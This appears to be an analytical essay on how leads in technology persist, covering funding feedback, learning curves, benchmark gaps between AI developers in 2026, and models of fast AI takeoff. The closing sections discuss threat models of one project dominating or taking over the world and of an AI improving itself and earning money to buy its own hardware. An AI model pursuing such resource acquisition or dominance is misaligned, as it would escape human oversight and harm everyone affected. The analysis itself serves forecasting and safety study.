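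The value of a combines two steps, from progress to money and from money back to progress. If funding is proportional to progress raised to a power c, and progress is proportional to funding raised to a power b, then a is b × c over a full cycle. Even if investors favoured the leader heavily, with c = 2, a would be only 0.8 if b were 0.4. A 60:40 split in progress would then produce a 69:31 split in funding, but the next split in progress would be only 58:42.

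c will be large if investors and customers expect the best product to take the whole market, or if they can easily switch to whichever product is best this month. c will be smaller if customers want a second supplier in case the first fails or raises its prices, or if a government pays for a national competitor. Some investors also prefer the runner-up because its shares are cheaper.

In research, b is usually below one because people try the most promising ideas first, so ten times the money rarely brings ten times the discoveries. Leaks and copying lower it further, since some of what the leader pays for helps its rivals. But b can be above one where a project needs a minimum amount of money to work at all, as the atomic bomb did.

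### What experience is worth

Firms usually get better at making something as they make more of it. Microchips are an extreme example, because making them requires great precision and cleanliness. When a factory starts making a new chip, as many as 90% may be faulty, but with experience that share can fall below 10%.

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured this for seven generations of computer memory chips, using every independent supplier's quarterly shipments from 1974 to 1992. They found that costs fell by about 20% each time experience doubled. This is a learning curve,

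C = kE^(−0.32),

where C is the cost of a chip, E is experience and k is a constant. (Doubling E multiplies C by 2^(−0.32), which is about 0.8.)

However, firms also learned from one another. A firm learned three times as much from making an extra chip itself as it did when a competitor made one. But there are usually several competitors, and a firm could learn more from their combined output than from its own. If a firm made 20 of every 100 chips in the world, the 80 made by its competitors would add as much to its experience as making about 27 more itself.

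For example, suppose two firms have made 60 million and 40 million chips. The leader's experience is 60 + 40/3, or about 73, and the follower's is 40 + 60/3, or 60. The follower's costs are then about 7% higher than the leader's. If neither firm had learned from the other, they would be about 14% higher, so learning from each other halves the leader's cost advantage.

Irwin and Klenow found that knowledge passed between firms in different countries as easily as between firms in the same country. They also found no sign that Japanese firms learned faster than others, though many Americans at the time believed they did.

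The length of a lead depends more on whether experience with one generation of chips helps with the next. Some American officials and industry groups feared that a country which dominated one generation would have an advantage in all later ones. Irwin and Klenow found little evidence of this: experience with the previous chip lowered the cost of the next in only two of seven generations, and only weakly. Followers could therefore start each generation on fairly equal terms.

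Yet the Korean company Samsung led several generations in a row. Lieberman and Montgomery cite research suggesting that it used the profits from each new chip to be first with the next. Because it was first each time, it had most of the market and little competition on price for a while. Cash apparently carries over from one generation to the next more easily than experience does.

Experience can also be lost. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a 1998 article, argues that chip makers learn through deliberate efforts to reduce faults, and that some of this knowledge is specific to the place where they developed the process, so they lose part of it when they move the process to another factory. The economist Lanier Benkard found a similar loss in the production of the Lockheed TriStar airliner. The labour needed for each aircraft fell at first, but rose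 again after Lockheed cut production in the 1970s, because workers had left or moved to other jobs and their replacements had to learn the work.

When firms forget what they have learned, old experience counts for less, which favours whichever firm is producing the most now. A leader that pauses may therefore lose more than the time the pause takes. An AI developer that paused for a year to check its work might lose some of its best people, although it would still have its code and records.

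### Reputation

In 1968 Merton, the sociologist who had studied multiple discoveries, coined the term "Matthew effect" for the tendency of famous scientists to get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. The name comes from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have plenty. The effect is hard to measure because famous scientists may simply be better.

Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt avoided this problem by studying grants for young researchers in the Netherlands. They compared applicants who scored just high enough to win with those who narrowly missed, since the two groups were almost equally good. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much research funding as the narrow losers, partly because many of the losers stopped applying for other grants.

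Pierre Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang found a much weaker effect on how scientists judge one another's work. They counted citations of papers that American scientists had published before winning a prestigious appointment from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. The papers had not changed, so any increase had to come from reputation. Citations rose compared with those of similar papers by other scientists, but only slightly and briefly. The effect was larger when it was hard to tell how good a paper was.

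Reputation therefore seems to matter more to people betting on future work than to people who can inspect the work itself. An AI developer's customers can test a new model on their own tasks within hours, so a famous name should not protect a bad model for long. Investors have to guess how good the developer's models will be in three years, so they have more reason to rely on the developer's record.

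### A success that pays for the competition

A successful demonstration can also draw money to the whole field, including the leader's rivals. Commenting on the excerpt from Hanson's book that Muehlhauser posted, the technologist J. Storrs Hall gave the Wright brothers as an example. By his account, almost no money went into aviation before 1910. Then people realised that aeroplanes worked, and by the end of the 1920s an airline was running scheduled international passenger flights.

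The Wrights first flew in December 1903. In October 1905 Wilbur Wright covered 24 miles in one flight, farther than anybody in Europe would manage for about three years. The brothers then stopped flying until May 1908, partly because they didn't want anyone to study the machine before they had sold it. This kept their methods fairly safe, but it meant many people did not believe them, and buyers were reluctant to pay for an aircraft they had not seen fly.

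In August 1908 Wilbur finally flew in public, at a racecourse near Le Mans. French pilots saw at once that he had far better control in turns than they did. They were already building their own aeroplanes, and now they knew what to aim for. In July 1909 Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel. The next month, at a large air meeting in Reims, Henri Farman flew about 110 miles and broke the distance record that Wilbur had set in December. The American Glenn Curtiss won the main speed prize.

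The Wrights lost their clear lead about a year after publicly demonstrating their aircraft. They had a broad patent on their method of control and spent years suing competitors, with some success in the United States but little effect on progress in Europe. Most American pilots who fought in France during the First World War flew French or British aircraft.

A leader can lose ground by succeeding. Suppose a field gets $10 million of funding a year, and the leader receives 60% of it. After the leader gives an impressive demonstration, the total rises to $100 million, but the leader's share falls to 40% because investors also back several new companies. The leader's budget grows nearly sevenfold, from $6 million to $40 million, while its rivals' combined budget grows fifteenfold, from $4 million to $60 million.

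A leader can avoid this by keeping quiet, but only if it already has enough money. The Wrights needed buyers, and a company that needs billions of dollars from investors usually has to show them some of its work.

### Money and computing power in AI

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had roughly the same effect on AI as the flights at Le Mans had on aviation. The transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, was already five years old, and there had been many earlier chatbots, so OpenAI was an early leader in Golder and Tellis's terms. It soon had competition because investors and large technology companies also funded its rivals.

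Since then the largest sums have gone to a handful of developers. The Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax raised a little over $1 billion between them by selling shares to the public in January 2026. Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round the following month. Much of this money buys computing power. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that OpenAI spent even more.

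The funding rule gives a rough way to tell whether such a gap feeds on itself. If one developer has R times as much computing power as another, the rule turns R into R^a by the next round. With a = 2, a tenfold gap would become a hundredfold gap in one round. Even with a = 1.1 and a new round every year, it would grow to about

10^(1.1³) ≈ 21

after three years. But Epoch AI's guess is that the overall gap in computing power between Chinese and American developers has not changed much over time. This suggests that a has been close to one, at least until recently.

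This evidence is weak, though. Epoch AI has data on how much computing power developers use to train particular models, but not enough on their total budgets, and the gap in training compute has grown somewhat. American export controls also restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy, however much money investors offer them. Comparing developers in the same country would avoid that problem.

Several things could push a above one. Some new methods, including the transformer according to Epoch AI, save more computing power the more of it a developer uses, so the richest developers gain the most from them. Richer developers can also pay researchers more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. The leading American developers will soon have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars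 each. Epoch AI therefore thinks that China is unlikely to narrow the gap much in the next two or three years, and Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said that it may be widening. The leader may also be able to use its own AI systems to speed up its research.

Followers have other advantages. A shortage of chips gives researchers a reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of computing power, while a developer with an enormous training run has more to lose if such an idea fails. Followers can also sell a slightly worse model for much less, and many customers don't need the best one. Google, Meta and Alibaba can pay for AI research out of the profits of their other businesses, so they can keep competing for years without having to persuade outside investors. Engelbart's team, by contrast, broke up after losing most of its funding.

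Network effects, which helped lock in some earlier technologies, are probably weaker for AI models. A chatbot is almost as useful to its first customer as to its millionth, whereas a telephone is useless if nobody else has one. Companies may still find it hard to switch models after building software around one. Strong network effects do not always help pioneers. Lieberman and Montgomery describe a study of 45 office products and household goods in which network effects shortened pioneers' survival on average, though they lengthened it for more radical or technologically advanced products.

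#### When investors lose confidence

Investors can also stop funding the leaders. According to Epoch AI, research costs were the main reason AI companies were not yet profitable in early 2026, so they depended on investors to cover their losses. In the autumn of 2026, shares tied to AI fell sharply, partly because investors doubted that the spending would pay off. This is the first serious test of how much the leaders' position depends on investors' confidence.

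A general loss of confidence reduces total funding without necessarily changing each rival's share. If every budget fell by half, a leader with ten times a follower's budget would still have ten times as much. The whole field would slow down, and followers would take longer to reach the leader's current level.

A funding slump would hurt some developers more than others. A developer with many paying customers can keep going on its revenue, and one that belongs to a profitable company can keep going on its parent's. A young company with neither would have to cut its spending first, even if its models were very good. Nervous investors may also put what money they still have into the safest-looking company, which would raise its share of funding just when the total is falling. But a leader that has promised to pay for huge data centres years in advance has more to lose from a slump than a follower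 that rents a few thousand chips.

It is too early to tell which of these effects is stronger. Developers ordered the chips they are using now before shares fell, and a fall in share prices affects research budgets only when a company next needs to raise money. If the leaders' spending on computing power keeps growing through 2027 while the stock market stays low, their customers are probably paying for most of it. If the leaders have to cut back and companies with other sources of income catch up, much of their lead depended on investors' money.

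## How long leads between AI developers have lasted

The leading American AI developers have had roughly ten times as much computing power as their Chinese competitors, yet most estimates from 2026 put their lead at four to ten months. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been even closer to one another, and the leader changed several times during the year.

### How to measure a gap

Developers and outside testers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. One benchmark is seldom enough, because the best models soon get nearly everything right and testers rarely run every model on it. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method resembles one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that each model has a single capability, C, while each benchmark has a difficulty,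 D, and a slope, s, which measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

so a model whose capability equals the difficulty gets half marks. A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores. This puts two models on the same scale even if nobody gave them the same tests.

Researchers convert scores into time by finding when the leader first passed the follower's current score. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, and Epoch AI scored it higher than any earlier open-weight model.

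| Model | Developer | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 |

GPT-5 scored slightly lower than Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro scored higher, so the leaders passed Kimi's level when Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 came out 153 days later, a gap of about five months. Epoch AI had no higher score for a newer open-weight model, so the gap kept growing by a day every day and had reached 191 days when the analysis ended on 28 May.

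Epoch AI averages the gap between closed and open-weight models over every day in a period. Its main figure for January to May 2026 is four months, but that depends on a generous rule for ties. Epoch AI re-estimates the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counts the open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the re-estimates. The average gap is six months if the open-weight model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, which is probably closer to what most people mean by a gap.

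These figures cover only leads that have already closed.

### Why the estimates differ

In October 2025 Epoch AI found an average gap of only three months for open-weight models since the start of 2023. Its separate comparison of countries, over nearly the same period, found Chinese models seven months behind American ones on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. These results seem inconsistent, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Part of the reason for the difference is probably that Meta, an American company, made the best open-weight models for much of 2023 and 2024. The comparison of countries also used a stricter rule for ties, counting two models as level only if their scores were within one point.

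The 14 months is the time between OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed it. Earlier gaps could be longer. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, and Meta did not offer researchers the weights of OPT-175B, a model of the same size built to match GPT-3, until May 2022. A few other companies had trained models that large sooner but did not release the weights.

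Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argued in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the time open-weight models take to catch up has roughly halved with each new era. They used different tests for each of three periods, because old tests stop separating good models. Open-weight models matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 17 months after OpenAI launched it in March 2023. They took 8.5 months to match o1 and 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

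The trend is weaker than it looks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the third set of tests, and open-weight models took six months to match GPT-5.2. The figure for o1 also depends heavily on which tests are used. DeepSeek-R1 matched o1 at competition mathematics after about four months, but it was still 12 points behind on the mix of tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose. That gap didn't close until DeepSeek-R1 was updated in May 2025.

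#### Public and private tests

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks measured how long after a closed model passed a round score, such as 40%, an open-weight model did the same. The gap was four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Both gaps had grown since January 2025, the opposite of what Cloutier and colleagues found.

One model's results also differed between public and private tests. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The model was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, according to DeepSeek's own results, but about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old, according to CAISI's. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved on five of CAISI's nine benchmarks.

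| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | Public | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Public | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Public | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Mostly private | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | Private | 44 | 60 | 78 |

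CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick the ones on which DeepSeek would do badly. On its combined scale, every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, which multiplies the odds by

10^(460/400) ≈ 14.

On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. A model can trail by only a few points on public tests and still do much worse on unfamiliar work.

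The likely reason is that training prepared the models for the public tests. Developers may train on tasks very like the benchmark's, or fail to remove its questions from their training data. The difference could also come from the testers' setup. Testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured server can make a model perform worse. CAISI checked for this by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results on its own setup, so training of this kind probably explains most of the difference for that model.

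#### Computer security and other skills

The gap between closed models and those that anyone may download gives defenders time to prepare. If a closed model is good at breaking into computers, its developer can watch for misuse, but nobody can do this once a downloadable model is equally good at it.

The British government's AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier on cyber tasks by four to seven months in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2 from Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai). On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older. On a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute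 treated the second result as weaker evidence because it had fewer tests of that kind.

Newer figures in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* are similar. In October 2026 Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the next version, six to seven months behind in computer security. In September it found open-weight models about seven months behind at working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture. An estimate from August 2025 was that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the frontier within a year.

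Together, these estimates show no clear trend since early 2025. The gap seems to have narrowed in computer security and widened in some other subjects, but has stayed at several months.

### Kimi K3 and the value of a point

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, then by far the largest open-weight model, and people began to ask whether China had caught up. In Moonshot's published results, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's week-old GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks.

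In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) put Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind based on a preliminary ECI score of 155.5. Programming and agent tasks, where Kimi K3 was strong, made up more than half of the Intelligence Index's weight. Kimi K3 was much weaker at difficult mathematics, scoring below a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

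Kimi K3 was also well behind in computer security. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 had completed 11, and the best American models 28.5. On a separate set of 41 flaws in Google's Chrome browser, the best American models took full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

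The apparent gap between Kimi K3 and the leading models tripled within two months, partly because the tests changed. In July Artificial Analysis (2026) put Kimi K3 within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was then in first place. In September Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were the best open-weight models at 44 points, nine behind the new leaders at 53, according to a post that the newsletter The Code copied. Claude Fable 5 scored 50, six points ahead of Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis had replaced some of its tests in the meantime. Of the six points by which the gap grew, three came from that change and three from newer American models.

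The ECI has the same problem. In Epoch AI's October 2025 scores, GPT-5 was four to six points ahead of OpenAI's earlier model o3, depending on how long GPT-5 was allowed to think. By May 2026, with more test results, Epoch AI put the difference at less than three points, though neither model had changed.

How much time a gap in points represents also depends on how fast scores are rising. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. A gap of eight points is about seven months at the faster rate and 16 months at the slower one, so a follower's lag in months can shrink even while its gap in points grows.

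### First place among the leading developers

The largest American developers have been much closer to one another than to the open-weight models. The table shows who led the Intelligence Index at different times in 2026. Artificial Analysis changed the tests several times, so scores in different rows can't be compared. The first two rankings come from two articles in The Decoder, *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* and *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

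| Time in 2026 | Top of the index |
|---|---|
| Start of the year | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) 50, Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) 49, Gemini 3 Pro (Google) 48 |
| February | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) 57, Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) 53, GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) 51 |
| June | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), nearly five points ahead of any other developer |
| July | Claude Fable 5, with GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) within a point |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) and GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) 53, Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) 48 |
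| Late October | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) |
| Mid-November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) and GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), followed by Gemini 4 Neon (Google) |

Anthropic's lead of nearly five points in June was the largest of these, and OpenAI had almost caught up a month later. Some leads lasted longer. On the ECI, nobody passed OpenAI for 103 days after it released GPT-5 in August 2025.

A strong developer can fall behind and recover quickly, as Google did in 2026. It led in February, then missed its June target for releasing Gemini 3.5 Pro. By early September its best model ranked tenth, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). Artificial Analysis at the time ranked Google seventh among developers, behind two Chinese companies. Less than eight weeks later, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place, although only selected users could try it. Anthropic and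 OpenAI were ahead again within three weeks.

Small differences between the top models' scores mean little. Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Pro two points above GPT-5.2 in its comparison of countries, but its May 2026 scores put GPT-5.2 ahead by 0.3 points, so who led in the winter of 2025 depends on when one looked up the scores. It is safer to say that the leading two or three developers have usually been within about three months of one another, and sometimes within a few weeks.

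### Why nobody has pulled away

People usually give five reasons for such close competition: published research, staff who change employers, similar chips, distillation and similar spending. All five probably contribute, but they explain different gaps.

Distillation, or training on a rival's outputs, explains little about which developer leads. It can bring a developer close to its rival's level, but overtaking requires something else, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each overtaken the others. The timing of two models in April 2026 is further evidence. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April without making it generally available, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later. UK AISI considered both models' gains in computer-security skill among the largest it had ever measured. Sixteen days is too short to study a rival's model and train another one, so OpenAI must already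 have been close.

Published research, including the transformer, gave all these developers a common starting point. It explains less well why they have stayed close, because they have published much less in recent years and the gaps have not grown much. Developers don't need the same chips to stay close either. Google trains its models on chips it designs, while OpenAI has relied mainly on Nvidia's, and both have been first.

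Meta's experience offers some evidence that hiring researchers from the leading developers helps a company catch up. Meta had plenty of money and chips when it released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, but by Epoch AI's scores OpenAI had passed that model's level almost seven months earlier. That summer Meta hired researchers from the leading developers. Its next major model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and was only about two months behind. The new staff probably helped a good deal, but Meta was also spending far more on data centres by then, so we can't tell how much of the improvement was due to hiring.

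Computing power seems necessary but not sufficient. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, xAI used more than seven times as much to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used to train GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored lower.

The Chinese models are harder to explain by spending. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5, and came within two points of its score less than six months later. Suppose that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given score to a third each year. Making up an elevenfold disadvantage would then take

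log 11 / log 3 ≈ 2.2 years.

Doing this in six months through better methods alone would require them to improve about 120-fold a year. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and OpenAI may have used its computing power inefficiently, but the difference is large enough to suggest that Moonshot benefited from what others had found out. It could have done so through distillation or by knowing which approaches had worked.

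Those two are difficult to tell apart. The blogger scaling01 noticed that Chinese developers had been improving faster than American ones on the Intelligence Index since about August to October 2025, and wondered whether large-scale distillation began then. But the Chinese developers could also have started practising harder for the tests in the index. scaling01 had also looked only at the two fastest-improving Chinese companies.

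Copying also helps the leaders. Epoch AI points out that a large developer can read a smaller one's papers and study its open-weight models, then apply what it learns with far more computing power. This may be one reason open-weight models keep catching up with models that used to lead but never catch the current leader.

### Models that outsiders can't test

Every gap so far runs from one public release to another, but developers have their models before they release them. If the leader waits u months before releasing a model and the follower waits v months, then

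true gap = public gap + u − v.

If both developers wait equally long before releasing their models, the gap between the releases equals the leader's actual lead. If the releases are five months apart, but the leader waited four months and the follower waited one, the leader was eight months ahead.

The leading developers have sometimes waited months to release their models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement, and the first model of that class on general release, Claude Fable 5, came out in June. Chinese developers probably release their models sooner after training, partly because they do less safety testing, though outsiders seldom know when they finish training.

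Mythos Preview also shows why the length of a closed lead is a poor guide to the length of one that is still open. Kimi K3's score in July was one that American models had passed about five months earlier. But it was still well below that of Mythos Preview, which scaling01 estimated at 161 on the ECI. If Chinese models as a group stay on trend, one will reach that score around March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Moonshot's models have improved faster, and on their trend one would reach it in late December 2026. If either forecast is right, Anthropic's lead in April 2026 was almost twice the gap measured in July, or more.

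The part of the lead that comes from unreleased models may now be growing. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. Staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Nobody outside the companies has measured how much better these models are. The companies could use them for their own research while public rankings showed a close race.

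Keeping the strongest models internal would also stop competitors from distilling them. If Chinese models then overtook the best models on sale without their progress slowing, most of their improvement would have to be coming from something other than distillation.

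## What happens to a lead when progress speeds up

If developers use their unreleased models for research, AI progress could become much faster, and a lead of a few months might then be worth more than it is today. In a 2019 article, Kokotajlo tried to work out how much more, starting from Christiano's remark that he expected the future to be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people took this to mean that no single project could dominate, since many projects would advance side by side and borrow from one another. Kokotajlo accepted the remark but still saw at least a 30% chance that one project would become able to take over the world, whether or not it tried.

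### Why a short lead might be decisive

Kokotajlo began with military history. He thought that several times in the past three centuries, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier. For instance, he guessed that if all of Germany in 1939 had appeared in 1910, it would have had about a 90% chance of beating everyone else combined. Thirty years of progress takes three years at 10 times the speed and 0.3 years, or just under four months, at 100 times the speed. He reasoned that if a thirty-year lead used to be enough, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough at those speeds.

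In Kokotajlo's model, every project can use all public discoveries plus any it has made and kept secret. The project with the most secret discoveries therefore has the most to work with, even if the others together discover far more. Having more to work with also helps it make new discoveries slightly faster, so its stock of secret discoveries grows.

Leaks and the need for revenue normally push discoveries into the open. Kokotajlo doubted that either pressure would become 10 to 100 times stronger just because research had sped up, since the spies and employees would still be human. Investors were already patient. DeepMind was losing something like a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept funding it. Britain's bans on exporting machinery had failed, but Britain had to keep secrets across a whole economy for decades, while an AI company might need to keep its own for only a few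 years.

He imagined a project that starts a year ahead and loses half its lead to spying, sales and leaks. He compared the remaining six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but multiplying six months by 10 to 100 gives only 5 to 50 years. Six months would meet his own thirty-year standard only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

### The mistake Kokotajlo found

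A few months later, Kokotajlo noticed that he had wrongly taken a growing hoard of ideas to mean that the lead, measured in years, was growing too. As far as he could tell, none of his critics had spotted the error.

Suppose that a leader has 300 private ideas and the follower gains 100 ideas a year. The lead in time is

300 / 100 = 3 years.

If the whole field then speeds up tenfold, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas amount to a lead of only 0.3 years. The table also shows the lead needed to dominate, assuming that thirty years is enough at the old speed.

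| | Follower gains 100 ideas a year | Follower gains 1,000 ideas a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lead that 300 private ideas give | 3 years | 0.3 years |
| Private ideas needed for a 3-year lead | 300 | 3,000 |
| Lead needed to dominate | 30 years, or 3,000 ideas | 3 years, or 3,000 ideas |

Dominating takes a lead of 3,000 ideas at either speed, and the leader is 300 ahead. Measured in years, the speed-up shortens both the lead it needs and the lead it has by the same factor. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* therefore concluded that if the leader makes only a small part of the field's progress, keeping a three-year lead through the speed-up would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century.

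This treats all ideas as equally valuable, which they aren't. One reader of the review suggested that a project might get an overwhelming advantage in a single important capability without being far ahead in general. A developer only 300 ideas ahead could be in that position if most of those ideas concerned breaking into computers.

### When everyone keeps secrets, and when hardly anyone does

What happens to the lead depends on whether the follower's 1,000 ideas a year come from its own work or from research that everyone can read.

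Suppose first that every developer keeps its discoveries secret and that each one's total doubles every year. The leader has made 200 discoveries and the follower 100, so the leader is one year ahead. Three years later they have 1,600 and 800. The gap has grown from 100 discoveries to 800, but the follower still needs one year to reach the leader's current total. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one sets off three seconds before the other, it stays three seconds ahead, even as the distance between them grows.

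The doubling isn't essential. If x is the number of ideas a developer has, and its pace depends only on x, then

dx/dt = f(x),

and the follower goes through the same stages as the leader, always the same time later, whatever the function f is.

Now suppose that most progress is public. Kokotajlo compared this to a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. Suppose that after a tenfold speed-up, public research gives everyone 900 new ideas a year, while the leader finds another 100 in secret and the follower another 90. If the leader starts 300 ideas ahead, it is 330 ahead after three years. But the follower now gains 990 ideas a year, so the lead measured in time has fallen from about three years before the speed-up to four months.

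#### Adding leaks

Secrets also leak, and a small extension of the model allows for this. Let public research supply p new ideas a year to everyone. The leader finds u more in secret, and each of these reaches the follower after a delay of d years. The follower finds nothing in secret itself. Once this has gone on for a while, the leader always has ud ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains p + u a year. The lead in time is therefore

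T = d × u / (p + u),

which is the delay multiplied by the leader's in-house share of all new ideas.

With a delay of one year, a leader that makes 10% of the new discoveries in-house is about five weeks ahead. At 30% it is three and a half months ahead, and at 90% almost eleven months. Its lead can never be longer than the delay. One year is a reasonable guess for the delay, since firms in Mansfield's survey usually understood a rival's new product within about a year, and ideas from the atomic bomb projects leaked in roughly two months to two years.

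A general speed-up multiplies p and u by the same factor, so T doesn't change in the long run. The lead shrinks at first, because the old hoard is worth less, and recovers once the leader has spent d years building a bigger one. This brings back part of Kokotajlo's original argument, because if leaks depend on people changing jobs and talking to one another, d may stay at about a year while progress per year increases tenfold.

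Kokotajlo still thought that doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a speed-up lasting several years would probably be enough for a single company to dominate. With a one-year delay, the formula gives such a company a lead of 0.3 years, at the bottom of the range he had considered decisive.

### A leader whose own AI does the research

The strongest argument that a leader could run away from its rivals is that its in-house share could rise close to 100%. If thousands of copies of its own model make most of its discoveries in its own data centres, it hardly needs papers from universities and other companies, and its rivals learn about those discoveries only through leaks.

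Yudkowsky set out the conditions for this in a later paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asked why, if knowledge helps people create more knowledge, the country that knows the most doesn't keep pulling further ahead. China's economy, for example, was growing at about 8% a year while Australia's grew at about 3%. He argued that knowledge crosses borders, so a poorer country can easily import what others have already worked out. But useful mutations in our ancestors never reached the chimpanzees, who fell further and further behind.

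He then described two extremes. In a local takeoff, a few leading projects publish little, their systems are too different to share improvements, and one finds a key improvement that nobody else has. After that, each improvement by its AI leads, on average, to more than one further improvement, so progress sustains itself. In a global takeoff, many similar systems trade improvements, and a developer earns more by selling an innovation than by hiding it.

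Yudkowsky thought that a local takeoff could turn a lead of only seven days into a technological gulf. This doesn't contradict the comparison with the two cars, because the lead can stay at seven days while the amount of progress in a week becomes enormous. For example, suppose that a developer's pace is proportional to the square of its level, so that dx/dt = x². Its level at time t is then

x = 1 / (c − t),

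which would become infinite at time c. Take a follower exactly one week behind. When the leader is 52 weeks from that point, its level is 2% higher than the follower's. With one week to go it is twice as high, and with a tenth of a week to go it is 11 times as high. Nothing real becomes infinite, but the growth would only have to continue for long enough to let the leader stop its rivals.

Yudkowsky expected something close to a local takeoff, mainly because he expected AI to get large returns from improving itself. He was less confident of this than he had been in the 2008 debate. Chess programmers had made faster progress once they could share open-source code, and he said that this and Hanson's arguments had moved him towards taking a global takeoff seriously.

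The leading developers of 2026 partly fit both descriptions. There are only a few of them and they publish much less than they used to, as in a local takeoff. But they build similar systems, so a useful idea that leaks from one can probably help the others.

#### What money can buy

Even an AI that does all of its own research needs chips to run on. Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, used this to ask how far a project could cut itself off from the rest of the economy. In his model an AI can spend its effort on improving its own algorithms, S, or on earning money to buy hardware, H. How intelligent it becomes depends on

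S^α × H^β,

where α and β measure how much algorithms and hardware matter. To improve as fast as possible, it should spend a share of its effort on algorithms equal to

α / (α + β).

If hardware and algorithms matter equally, the AI should spend half of its effort earning money to buy hardware. If algorithms matter three times as much, it should spend a quarter. These shares stay the same when hardware becomes cheaper or the AI's work earns more.

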